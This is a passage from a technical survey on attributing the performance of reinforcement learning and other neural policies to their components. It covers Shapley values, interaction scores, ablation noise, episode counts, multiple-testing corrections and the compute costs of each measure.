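Oh and colleagues report enough transplant results to calculate both kinds of score for real robot policies. The two components are the weight changes in the timestep modules and those in the attention and feed-forward modules. All figures are in percentage points of success.

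| Policy | Total gain | Shapley value, timestep modules | Shapley value, attention and feed-forward | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 35.9 | 19.7 | 16.3 | +25.5 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 4.6 | −8.8 |

The timestep modules get about half the credit in both policies (55% and 51%). The interactions are large and have opposite signs, reflecting synergy in GR00T N1.5 and redundancy in GR00T N1.6.

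The sign of the interaction can also depend on how components are removed. Setting a removed copy to 1 instead of 0 makes the copying policy always output 1. Removing either copy or both then lowers performance by 0.5, so the interaction becomes +0.5. The components still hold the same information, but the surviving copy can no longer affect the action. A positive interaction may therefore result from a disruptive replacement value rather than synergy in the intact policy.

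With more than two components, the score also depends on which others are active. Suppose a policy has three copies of the bit. Removing any two from the intact policy does not lower its performance, because the third remains, so a test of pairs detects no interaction. The table compares this test with four other ways to score a pair. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) introduced one of them, and *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) introduced another.

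| Score for a pair | Other components active | Result with three copies | Do single and pair scores sum to the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the intact policy | All | 0 | No |
| Möbius term | None | −0.5 | No, larger groups need terms too |
| Shapley interaction index | Average over sets | −0.25 | No |
| Shapley–Taylor index | Average that favours small sets | −0.33 | Yes |
| Faith-Shap | Best fit to all sets | −0.25 | Yes |

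All five scores are correct, but they measure different things. An engineer who wants to prune a working policy needs to know how removing parts affects the intact policy, but has to test removing all three copies together to find out that one of them must stay.

The three copies also show that scores for larger groups are hard to interpret. Each copy alone adds 0.5, which makes 1.5 in total. The three pairs together subtract 1.5, so the Möbius term for the trio has to be +0.5 to bring the total back to 0.5. That term is positive only because the overlaps were subtracted too many times, not because the copies have any synergy.

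### Which parts of a search agent improved

The most direct application to reinforcement learning, *CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026), scores types of decision rather than parts of a network. It studies language models trained to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and divides each response into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and writing the final answer. Either the trained model or the model from before reinforcement learning can perform each role, which gives 16 possible assignments. The paper tests all 16, switching between models as needed within a response and running each search as it comes up.

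The table gives results for two agents on 1,000 questions, in percentage points of exactly matching answers.

| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain from training | 31.6 | 19.5 |
| Gain from trained reasoning alone | 0.1 | 11.0 |
| Gain from trained search decisions alone | −2.5 | 6.2 |
| Gain from trained queries alone | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Gain from trained answers alone | 7.0 | 13.8 |
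| Sum of these four gains | 7.0 | 34.6 |
| Shapley value of reasoning | 10.3 | 7.0 |
| Interaction of reasoning and search decisions | +8.8 | −2.5 |
| Interaction of reasoning and answers | +2.1 | −8.9 |

Reasoning has a substantial Shapley value in both agents, but for nearly opposite reasons. In the Llama agent, better reasoning does not help unless the trained model also controls other roles. In the Qwen agent, it helps a great deal alone, but its benefit overlaps with those of the other improvements. The gains from improving each role alone add up to less than a quarter of the total gain from improving them all in the Llama agent, and to nearly twice the total in the Qwen agent.

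The largest pairwise interactions are probably real, but the interactions among all four roles may not be. Chandradevan and colleagues report that repeated runs vary by about one point. A pairwise interaction combines four measurements, so independent errors of one point in each would give it an error of about two points. The four-way interaction combines all 16 measurements, so its error would be about four points. Across the eight cases they analyzed in detail, the four-way interactions ranged from −4.1 to +3.3.

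The scores also depend on what counts as success. In a larger Qwen model, the answer role received 38% of the credit when answers had to match exactly but −5% under more lenient scoring, because much of its apparent contribution was better formatting.

### Shapley values for neurons

Researchers in biology were removing several parts at once and treating the results as a cooperative game well before deep networks became common, as in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied this approach to large image classifiers. They scored 17,216 filters (neurons that respond to a pattern anywhere in an image) in the Inception-v3 network, replacing each removed filter's output with its average.

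Removing the 10 filters with the highest scores cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. The ranking clearly identifies filters that the network needs, but comparison with random filters is a weak test. The result doesn't show that the scores add up, since that would require comparing the sum of the 20 scores with the 66 percentage points of accuracy lost.

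Averaging over all orders also means that a filter's score in a deep network comes mostly from networks with moderate damage. In a random order, half of a filter's marginal contributions come when most of the other filters are missing, and a network that damaged classifies nothing correctly whether or not the filter is present. Ghorbani and Zou save computation by counting these contributions as zero.

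*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 "experts", which are alternative feed-forward networks arranged eight to a layer across 32 layers. Removing the most important expert cut average accuracy on the paper's simple tasks by 16% from a baseline of 87.8%, while removing the other seven in its layer had little effect. On school mathematics problems, removing one high-scoring expert did about as much damage as removing the 70 lowest-scoring ones, and removing the 40 highest-scoring ones reduced accuracy to zero.

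Dixit and colleagues conclude that many experts are redundant, but some may be idle, and a low Shapley value doesn't distinguish idle experts from redundant ones. If 70 experts were copies of one another, each would get a seventieth of their joint contribution and would look negligible, yet losing all of them could be disastrous. Removing the 70 together rules this out for most of the model's ability. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) proposes using Shapley values to choose which neurons to keep when capacity is limited. Copies cause the opposite problem there, because two valuable copies score equally and the ranking tends to keep both.

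Dixit and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the size of a neuron's weights and its Shapley value in small networks that had just enough neurons for the task and were trained without regularization (a training penalty that keeps weights small). The correlation was high in networks trained with regularization.

### A game player that recovers after a second removal

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compared single removals with Shapley values in a network of 19 neurons that plays the Atari game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm designed the network and set its weights, so the network did not learn by policy gradient. The network scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random play.

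Removing neuron 0 had little effect, but removing only its connection to itself was the most damaging single change to any connection. Neuron 0 triggers the action "do nothing", and its connection to itself keeps its activity low. Without that connection, an input excites the neuron and the agent freezes. Also removing the connection from that input restores normal play.

We can score this as a game worth 1 if the agent plays and 0 if it freezes. It freezes only when the exciting connection is present and the self-connection is absent. The self-connection then has a Shapley value of 0.5, the exciting connection has −0.5, and their interaction is +1. The interaction is strongly positive even though the two connections don't cooperate in any ordinary sense, since one only prevents the harm the other would do. Fakhar and Hilgetag's measured scores have the same signs.

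Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single removals give biased results, partly because neuron 0 has the highest Shapley value. They attribute its rank to its self-connection, but that explanation is incomplete. Removing the whole neuron removes both the safeguard and the danger it guards against, so the safeguard can't be the reason for having the neuron. If the question is whether neuron 0 can be deleted from the working agent, the single removal correctly shows that it can.

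### Explaining actions, returns and predictions

Most work on Shapley values in reinforcement learning scores features of a state, such as a position or a road sign, rather than neurons. It is still relevant to neurons because the choice of outcome causes the same confusion. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) found that earlier studies had applied Shapley values to a policy or to its value function (the predicted return from each state) without showing how the scores related to performance.

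Their later paper illustrates the difference with a car that passes two junctions, each with a sign giving a direction and a distance. One version of the car follows the direction and ignores the distance. If it can't see the direction, it turns at random. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second, a wrong turn ends the trip before the car reaches the destination. The table gives each feature's Shapley value for three outcomes.

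| Feature | Probability of the turn taken | Return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction, direction | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| First junction, distance | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction, direction | 0.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Second junction, distance | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The direction determines the turn at both junctions but affects the return only at the second. The distance never affects what the car does, but it gets as much credit for the prediction as the direction, because an observer can use either to tell how far the car still has to go. A prediction score can also be zero for information the player needs. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an optimal player always draws, so the predicted return is always zero and every square gets a prediction score of zero. But a player who couldn't see the opponent's two marks in a row would fail to block them and lose.

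A neuron's Shapley value for the critic's output would likewise explain a prediction and not the return.

Scoring features also requires choosing what replaces a missing one. *ReShap* (2026) warns that masking features can create states the policy never encounters. Beechey and colleagues instead average the policy's action probabilities over visited states that share the known features. This choice also affects the scores. If the distance is enough to determine the right turn, the two features split the credit equally.

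### Effects of decisions over time

Beechey and colleagues measure how features affect return by hiding them either in one state, with the policy acting normally everywhere else, or in every state. The effects in individual states need not sum to the effect of hiding the features everywhere, because a changed decision alters which states come next.

Suppose a policy must pick up a key and later use it to open a door to earn a reward of 1. Overriding either decision with a useless default action lowers the return by 1, and so does overriding both, as with the exclusive-or bits. Now suppose the policy also passes a second key, which it would take if it did not already have one. Overriding the decision at either key alone does not change the return, but overriding both lowers it by 1, as with the copies.

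Scores can also fail to add up when one decision keeps another from coming up. Suppose a wrong turn at one fork lowers the return by 0.3, and a wrong turn at a later fork lowers it by 0.4. If the first wrong turn leads to a path that bypasses the second fork, a policy that has both mistakes loses 0.3, not 0.7.

The identity given earlier expresses the return lost by an altered policy as an exact sum over time steps. But it averages over rollouts of the altered policy, so each term depends on all the overrides at earlier steps. Scores recorded on the intact policy's rollouts can't replace those terms unless the overrides are rare. If the policy misses the key 1% of the time and independently fails at the door 1% of the time, it loses 1.99% of its return, close to the sum of 2%. If both failure rates were 20% or both were 40%, the override rates that Pouget and colleagues used, the sums would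 be 40% and 80%, but the policy would lose 36% and 64%.

In the search agents, much of a decision's effect can depend on later steps. When Chandradevan and colleagues fixed the retrieved passages in two of these agents, so that a better query could no longer bring back better evidence, the credit for writing queries fell by 60% to 100%. Most of a query's value therefore came from what the agent read next.

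### What can be summed

Most of the measures add up over something, though often not over components.

| Score | Sum it over | What the sum gives |
|---|---|---|
| Squared weight change | Weights | The squared size of the whole update, not its effect |
| Gradient times a small change | Weights | The approximate change in return |
| Half the diagonal Fisher information times the squared change | Weights | The approximate divergence in actions, if the weights don't interact |
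| Susceptibility | Small changes to the starting states | One component's response to all the changes together |
| Loss from one ablation | Tasks, weighted by frequency | The loss on the mixture of tasks |
| Effect of a decision | Steps of the altered policy's rollouts | The lost return |
| Conditional mutual information | Components, in one fixed order | The information in the whole group |
| Shapley value | All the components | The intact return minus the return with everything removed |
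| Möbius terms | Every subset of a group, including the empty one | The return with only that group active |

Two of these sums are easy to misuse. Gradient times weight predicts the effect of removal only if the removal is a small change. In the earlier example, where weights of 0.1 and 10 multiply to give 1, the scores sum to 2, but removing both weights loses only 1. Shapley values cover only the return above $v(\emptyset)$, which may already be high. If removing every component left a Freeway agent that always presses "up", the Shapley values would cover only the return above that agent's score.

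Shapley values also sum correctly only over the full set of components. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data that applies equally to components. Suppose a policy succeeds only when it has at least one of components 1 and 2 and at least one of components 3 and 4. Each component has a Shapley value of 0.25, so the values of any two sum to 0.5, but components 1 and 3 together are worth 1 and components 1 and 2 together are worth 0.

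### Testing scores by removing random groups

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, test directly whether scores for components add up. The linear datamodeling score in *TRAK* (2023) is a similar test for training data, based on predicting the results of training on random subsets. For a policy's components, the test would have three steps.

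1. Remove many random groups of components and measure the return of each altered policy on new rollouts.
2. Predict the loss for each group by adding up its members' scores.
3. Compare predicted and measured losses, using groups that played no part in calculating the scores.

Shah and colleagues tested whether summed component scores predict a network's output after a group of components is removed, using three image classifiers with between 2,306 and 82,944 components. They obtained their own scores by removing a random 5% or 10% of the components many thousands of times and fitting a linear regression to the results. For every group size tested, these scores predicted the output on new groups better than scores from single removals or gradients did. A linear sum can therefore work well in a network with many interactions between components, as long as the scores come from networks with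 about as many components removed as in the case being predicted.

A high score on this test does not show that the predicted losses are the right size, because Shah and colleagues measure correlation, which ignores scale. If every joint loss were a third of the sum of the separate losses, as for layers 7 to 9 in *Accordion*, the correlation would be perfect even though every prediction was three times too large. The slope of measured against predicted losses would reveal this error.

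Random groups also seldom contain both members of a given redundant pair. If each group contains 5% of the components, only about one group in 400 includes both. Suppose the two copies from the copying policy are part of a large network. When one copy is missing, the other is missing too about 5% of the time, so regression gives each a score of about 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The predicted loss from removing both is then 0.05, while the true loss is 0.5. This error affects so few groups that the overall correlation hardly changes.

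A test for a policy should therefore also include deliberately chosen groups, such as all the low-scoring components, or neurons whose activities rise and fall together. None of the neuron rankings for reinforcement learning policies described above has passed such a test. Where predictions fail, adding terms for interactions between components can help. On a task with eight groups of training data, *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* found that every nonlinear model it compared predicted results better when used directly than when its individual scores were summed.

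## How noisy the scores are and what a stable score costs

Comparing predicted losses with measured ones is informative only if the measured losses are repeatable. Two scores for the same component usually differ, for one or more of the reasons in the table.

| Source of noise | What differs between two scores | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Random episodes | Starting states, chance events, sampled actions | More episodes |
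| Sampled gradients | The prompts and responses behind the average | More rollouts |
| Checkpoint | The step at which training stopped | Averaging over checkpoints |
| Training seed | Initial weights, order of the data, exploration | More training runs |
| The estimator's own settings | Replacement value, step size, bin width | No amount of sampling |

### Episodes, test maps and training runs

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated several of these sources in agents that search a small grid for a red ball. One kind of agent has a recurrent memory and the other has none. Reveron-Fonseca trained each kind with 30 seeds, tested every agent on the same 64 maps, and then replayed the final weights three more times with fresh random numbers for the choice of actions. With $n_s$ training seeds, $n_m$ maps and $n_r$ evaluations per run, the variance of the average success rate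 on those maps is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed} \times \text{map}}}{n_s n_m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_s n_m n_r}$$

Repeating the evaluation shrinks only the last term. Generalizing to maps outside the test set adds another term, $\sigma^2_{\text{map}}/n_m$, which shrinks only with more maps.

Agents with memory succeeded 25 percentage points more often than agents without it. Evaluation noise made up a quarter of the seed-to-seed variation in this gap, so evaluating each run three times instead of once only cut the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point gap from 43 to 36. The yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had "acquired" the task was 76% noise, and replaying the same checkpoints changed it for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Classifying components as "necessary" or "unnecessary" by a threshold probably has the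 same weakness, so reporting the size of the performance loss is safer.

The same arithmetic applies to a component's score. Suppose the true loss from removing a certain layer varies between training seeds with a standard deviation of 6 points, and measuring it in one policy has a standard error of 3.6 points. A score from one policy then has a standard error of 7.0 points. Running ten times as many episodes on that policy reduces this only to 6.1, while averaging over ten training runs, each with the original number of episodes, reduces it to 2.2. Scores for single neurons are harder to average across runs, because a neuron in one trained network has no natural counterpart in another.

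An effect can be statistically significant in every run and still not be a property of the training method. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured a "dependence gap" in the behaviour of policies trained by reinforcement learning. With a reward for accuracy, the gap was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for three seeds. The sign changed between runs, although each value was significant within its own run.

Robot policies trained by imitation show similar variation. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), four SmolVLA policies trained with 50 demonstrations and different seeds succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 trials, although the seed affected only the order of the data and the sampled noise. For ACT, another type of policy, results across the four seeds differed no more than chance allows. Variation between seeds is well known for whole algorithms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)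 recounts a 2018 study in which changing only the seed produced learning curves that did not overlap.

Large differences can remain clear despite this variation. Elliott and colleagues found that the learning coefficients of their 25 gridworld agents had standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85 in the three phases. If the values are roughly normally distributed, an agent in phase 3 has a higher coefficient than an agent in phase 2 about 98% of the time.

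More runs also can't show what a score means. Reveron-Fonseca trained agents whose memory state was erased at every step, and they did worse than the ordinary agents on all 20 seeds, by 28 points on average. Telling the erased network how many steps had passed restored 24 of the 28 points, so the ordinary agents' memory had mostly served to count steps. Without that test, the consistent drop could have been mistaken for strong evidence that the policy needs to remember what it has seen.

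### Sampled gradients

A gradient estimated from rollouts contains random error for every weight. Zhang and colleagues averaged 2,400 responses. Their bound limits a weight's gradient to the signal scale times the square root of the weight's Fisher information. The standard error of the estimate is roughly this maximum divided by $\sqrt{2{,}400}$, or 2% of it, so any true gradient below about 2% of its maximum is smaller than the standard error.

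Fisher information should be easier to estimate because it averages squares, which cannot cancel. If the derivatives were normally distributed, 800 rollouts would give each score a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/800}$, or 5% of its value. Heavier tails would make the error larger.

The noise also matters more near the end of training, because the true gradient of the return shrinks towards zero. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used gradients to score the records an agent learns from. Near convergence, most scores settled close to zero and noise dominated them.

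### The choice of checkpoint

Two checkpoints with the same return can be noticeably different policies. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) compared Atari agents before and after a single training update. The agents choose the action with the highest estimated value, and in a typical run that choice changed in about 10% of states. Late in training, when performance no longer improved, it still changed in about 5%. The median guess among over 50 practitioners was that a 10% change would take 1,000 updates.

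This churn makes a ranking of decisions depend on which checkpoint the experimenter saves. It may be milder in policies trained by policy gradient, where a small change in the weights shifts the action probabilities slightly instead of switching the chosen action. Schaul and colleagues measured changes in actions, not component scores, so it is unknown how much an ablation ranking changes between neighbouring checkpoints. Spreading the same number of episodes over ten checkpoints would average out much of this variation, but the scores would describe a stretch of training rather than the single policy in use.

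The Fisher scores of Zhang and colleagues come closest to a measurement of this noise. Of the 1% of weights with the highest scores before training, 76.7% were still in the top 1% after 250 updates and 73.2% after 1,000, so most of the disagreement appeared in the first 250 updates. The policy may have changed fastest at the start, or the scores may be so noisy that two estimates for the same policy would disagree about roughly a fifth of the top weights. Scoring the starting checkpoint again with new prompts and responses would distinguish these explanations.

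### The estimator's own settings

Collecting more data does not reduce some errors, such as those from the replacement value in an ablation or the sampler used to estimate susceptibilities. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes 49,588 sampled responses covering every component and checkpoint of a language model, with two chains for each. The chains moved the weights well beyond the intended neighbourhood, so the paper treats the results as responses to larger disturbances, separate from its local measurements.

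*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) estimates its uncertainty from the spread between independent chains. This spread captures random error, but chains that share a poor step size can all give nearly the same wrong answer. *Structural Inference* acknowledges that the effect of settings such as step size is poorly understood.

Successive samples in a chain are also correlated, so they contain less information than the same number of independent samples. If the correlation between neighbouring samples is 0.98 and decays geometrically as samples get further apart, 1,000 samples contain about as much information as 10 independent ones.

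### How many episodes an ablation needs

Unless the environment is small enough to calculate returns exactly, an ablation score is the difference between two noisy averages. Suppose returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the experimenter wants to detect a loss of $\delta$. The number of episodes needed for each policy is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \sigma^2\, (1 - \rho)}{\delta^2}$$

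The value 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real loss of size $\delta$ four times in five. The term $\rho$ is the correlation between the two policies' returns when they play with the same random seed, and it is zero if they play separate episodes.

With a spread of 100 and a loss of 10, each policy needs $2 \times 7.85 \times 100 = 1{,}570$ episodes if the two policies are run with separate seeds. If they share seeds and their returns have a correlation of 0.9, 157 pairs of episodes are enough. With a shared seed, an easy starting position raises both returns and a hard one lowers both, so most of the random variation cancels in the difference.

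The correlation is hard to predict. Once the altered policy takes a different action, the two episodes diverge, and later random numbers apply to different situations. In a long game, little correlation may remain by the end, and at a correlation of 0.5 the test needs 785 pairs. A short pilot run with both policies would give an estimate of the correlation.

The two kinds of agent in Reveron-Fonseca played the same maps with the same random numbers for sampling actions. The evaluation noise in the difference between them had a variance of 0.211 per episode, about the same as the sum of their separate noise variances (0.209). Sharing the action seeds therefore did not reduce the noise, although sharing the maps removed the effect of map difficulty. A policy with one neuron missing is much more similar to its original than those two agents were to each other, so sharing action seeds should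 reduce the noise more in that comparison, at least until the episodes diverge.

If a neuron is idle, shared seeds should give two identical episodes and a score difference of zero, but the software may not be that reproducible. *WorldToken* (2026) evaluated each of 50 robot policies three times on the same 1,150 episodes with identical seeds. The gap between a policy's highest and lowest success rates had a median of 1.39 percentage points and a maximum of 4.09. Running the unaltered policy twice with the same seeds measures this variation directly.

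On pass/fail tasks, detecting a drop in success rate from 50% to 45% takes about 1,560 separate episodes per policy. The robot study by Jia and colleagues used 450 episodes per layer. At a success rate of 92%, that is enough to reliably detect a gap of about 5 points between two layers, but too few to rank the action-expert layers.

### Small components have small effects

Halving the effect quadruples the number of episodes needed. In the example above, a neuron worth 1 point instead of 10 would need 15,700 pairs. A single weight usually matters far less than a neuron, so it would need even more.

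Image classifiers have the same problem even though their test images are fixed. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, set individual weights to zero and ranked them by the accuracy lost. They acknowledge that in large networks the changes in accuracy are close to the noise level. With 6,000 test images, accuracy can change only in steps of 0.017 percentage points, so most of the millions of weights in such a network are probably tied or nearly tied.

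That affects their main result, an overlap of only about 25% between the largest tenth of weights and the most damaging tenth, compared with 10% by chance. A ranking that is mostly noise would agree poorly with any other ranking, so some of the low overlap may come from measurement noise rather than a weak link between size and importance.

Small effects are even harder to measure in online reinforcement learning. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied how removing one training record changes the resulting policy. They describe an "extremely low signal-to-noise ratio", because one record hardly matters and every retraining run differs by chance. For their main test, they instead removed groups of records, drawing 100 random subsets of 4,096 records and retraining the policy 32 times without each subset.

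Even then, their best scores had rank correlations of only 0.19 and 0.22 with the measured effects on two simulated robots. Noise in the measured effects lowers these correlations, so the scores may be better than they appear. The experiment concerns training records, but anyone who retrains a policy without a single neuron faces the same difficulty.

### Testing a thousand neurons

An experimenter who tests 1,000 neurons at the 5% level should expect about 50 false positives even if none of the neurons affects the average return. Removing about half of those 50 neurons would appear to hurt the policy, and removing the rest would appear to help it. Isolated reports that a policy improved after losing some neurons therefore need a second test.

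False positives can easily outnumber true positives. If 20 of the 1,000 neurons are each worth 10 points, a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate would correctly flag 16 of them, along with about 49 of the 980 that have no average effect. About three-quarters of the neurons it flags as important would then be false positives.

The highest score is also too high on average, because the top-ranked neuron probably ranked first partly by chance. With 157 pairs, the standard error of each loss is 3.6 points. Suppose removing any one of the 1,000 neurons changes individual episodes but not the average return, and the returns of any two of the policies have a correlation of 0.9 on the same seed. Removing the top-ranked neuron would still appear to reduce the average return by about 8 points. If the experimenter compared each neuron with its own fresh episodes of the intact policy, the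 apparent reduction would be about 12 points, which is more than the real effect the experiment was designed to detect.

Small experiments exaggerate losses more. With 20 pairs, the standard error is 10 points, so a measured loss is significant only if it exceeds 19.6 points. A neuron with a true loss of 10 points therefore passes this test only when its measured loss is at least about twice its true loss.

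### Checking a ranking

Fresh episodes remove the bias in the top score. The experimenter ranks the neurons on one set of seeds, chooses the top few, and measures their losses again on seeds not used for the ranking. Reveron-Fonseca used a strict version of this for whole agents, holding back 64 new maps until the analysis plan was fixed and using them only once in the main comparisons.

Correcting for multiple tests limits false positives. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 significance level by the number of tests, so with 1,000 neurons, each neuron's p-value must be below 0.00005. Keeping 80% power then takes about 480 pairs per neuron instead of 157. Holm's method, which Reveron-Fonseca used, is slightly less demanding. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping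 at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

A statistically significant loss can still be too small to matter, so it helps to set a minimum size in advance. Reveron-Fonseca matched the networks for size and gave the memory-free agent the time, and found that memory still had an advantage of 3.3 points. This difference passed Holm's test but fell far short of the 15 points set beforehand, and Reveron-Fonseca counted the hypothesis as unsupported.

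Rank agreement shows whether the ordering as a whole is stable. If true losses vary between neurons with a standard deviation of 5 points and each measurement has an independent random error of about 3.6, scores from two repeats on the same policy will correlate at about 0.66. Raising the correlation to 0.9 takes about 720 pairs per neuron, or about 360 if all the neurons share the same episodes of the intact policy, because luck in those episodes then shifts every score equally.

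Agreement between repeats also provides a baseline for other comparisons. If the layer scores of two training seeds correlate at 0.5, but repeats on a single policy correlate at only 0.66, measurement noise accounts for most of the gap between 0.5 and a perfect correlation. Reveron-Fonseca found correlations of 0.81 and 0.70 between repeated success rates of the same trained agents, though these scores were for whole policies rather than small parts of them.

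Random components provide another baseline, but comparing against them shows less than it seems to. Chen, Yin and colleagues sorted an image classifier's weights by size, divided them into tenths, and compared the damage from changing each tenth with that from changing a random tenth. In one network, adding a constant to the largest weights lowered accuracy by 45.18 points, against 6.33 for random weights. Changing any of the six tenths with the smallest weights lowered accuracy by less than the random selection did, and they treat the loss from random weights as a noise floor.

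A random tenth of the weights includes about a tenth of the largest ones, which cause most of the damage when altered, so an effect smaller than that of a random tenth can still be distinguishable from zero. Comparing a selection with random components shows whether it is better than average. To find the noise floor, the experimenter has to test the unaltered policy again.

No published study seems to have reported how well a full ranking of neurons or attention heads in a reinforcement learning policy repeats on fresh rollouts. The available evidence is indirect and consists of the overlap of Fisher rankings between checkpoints, the shifting order of components across the gridworld runs, and the repeat measurements of whole agents described above.

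### What each measure costs

The table compares the computation needed to score a policy. The ablation and Shapley figures assume 1,000 neurons and 157 pairs of episodes per comparison. Every comparison uses the same 157 episodes of the intact policy, which are not included in the totals.

| Measure | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Size of weight updates | One subtraction per weight, given both checkpoints | No rollouts |
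| Diagonal Fisher information | One backward pass per rollout, for all weights at once | 800 rollouts (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Gradient of the return | The same, plus rewards | 2,400 rollouts (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Information, component set at random | Two forward passes per neuron and recorded state | 2 million passes for 1,000 states |
| Information, from recordings alone | Samples that grow with the number of possible combinations | About a million for two variables with 1,000 values each |
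| Ablation, one at a time | Components × episodes | 157,000 episodes |
| Ablation, all pairs | Pairs × episodes | 78 million episodes |
| Shapley values, exact | Every subset of components | About $10^{301}$ subsets |
| Shapley values, sampled | Orderings × components | At least 157,000 episodes |
| Susceptibilities | Separate sampling chains for each component | 30,000 steps per component in the gridworld |
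| Training one layer at a time | One training run per layer, task and seed | 540 runs for 36 layers |

On a real robot running continuously with one-minute episodes, 157,000 episodes would take 109 days. Testing all 499,500 pairs of neurons would take 149 years. Measuring how two neurons interact is even harder, because the interaction score combines four returns. If all four policies share seeds and their returns have a correlation of 0.9, detecting an interaction of 10 points takes twice as many episodes as detecting a loss of 10 points.

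Sampling steps also differ in how much computation they require. Elliott and colleagues used 4,800 levels in each of the 30,000 steps behind a gridworld learning coefficient, or 144 million levels for one score. Wang and colleagues used 12,000 steps on their 9-billion-parameter reward model, from four chains of 100 samples with 30 steps between samples. Their scores didn't need a separate set of chains for each component, a requirement that *Structural Inference* names as the main obstacle to scaling.

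The measures that take the least computation are also the narrowest. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the same update size every time, but that size doesn't show whether the policy depends on the weights that changed.

### Shortcuts and their errors

**Gradients instead of ablations.** Multiplying each neuron's activity by its gradient gives an estimate of the effect of removing that neuron, and one batch of rollouts is enough for all neurons. This can reduce the number of episodes needed from 157,000 to a few hundred, but the estimate fails when decisions are saturated, as the one-weight policy showed.

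Hu and colleagues replace the return itself, because raw returns made their scores too noisy. Their substitute is

$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{A}_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where the $N$ states $s_i$ and actions $a_i$ come from rollouts of a saved copy of the policy, and $\hat{A}_i$ estimates how much better each action was than that copy's average. The states stay fixed, which removes much of the noise. It also removes any effect of a changed policy on the states that it visits.

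Liu, Tang and colleagues tested how much leaving out such an effect matters. Their full method accounts for how removing a record affects both later weight updates and the data that the changed policy later collects. Ignoring the effect on later data made almost no difference on the two simulated robots. On FrozenLake, a small grid task, it lowered the average correlation with the measured effects of single removals from 0.69 to 0.46, although the lower figure had a standard error of 0.16.

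**Sampled orderings.** The experimenter removes the components one after another in a random order, rather than testing every subset, and records the change in return at each step. Each ordering gives one contribution for every neuron. If a neuron contributes equally in every order and neighbouring policies keep a correlation of 0.9, 157 orderings are needed. With 1,000 neurons and one episode per step, that takes 157,000 episodes, the same as ordinary ablation. If a neuron's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 50 points, about 350 orderings are needed. The error is random and shrinks with more orderings.

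Ghorbani and Zou made their calculation almost ten times faster with truncation, which stops each ordering once the network is too badly damaged to be worth testing. Truncation is riskier for a policy, because ablations of the Freeway agent suggest that a policy's score can recover as more parts are removed.

**Early stopping.** Ghorbani and Zou also keep a confidence interval for each neuron's score and continue sampling only the neurons whose intervals leave it unclear whether they belong in the top 100. In one image network, this cut the samples needed for most neurons from about 100,000 to fewer than 10,000, and the scores had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from the full calculation. Sampling stops early for neurons far from the cutoff, so their exact scores are less certain than whether they belong in the top 100.

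Cruder versions can produce more false positives or miss important neurons. Testing after each of ten equal batches of episodes, and stopping once the result is significant, raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 19%. Screening every neuron with 20 pairs and keeping the top fifth for a full test cuts the total from 157,000 episodes to about 51,000. But if most neurons have no average effect, this screen discards more than a quarter of the neurons worth 10 points.

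The experimenter can first divide 1,000 neurons into 20 groups of 50 and remove each group, then test single neurons only in the groups that matter. If four groups matter, the total is about 34,500 episodes. Groups also tend to have larger effects than single neurons, and an effect of 40 points needs a sixteenth as many episodes as an effect of 10.

The errors come from interactions between neurons. The procedure misses two neurons that can replace each other if they are in different groups. If they are in the same group, removing the whole group matters, but removing either neuron alone does not. A neuron whose removal helps can also cancel out one in the same group whose removal hurts. Repeating the procedure with a different random grouping would expose some of these cases. With four groups to follow up each time, two rounds would still take less than half as many episodes as testing every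 neuron separately.
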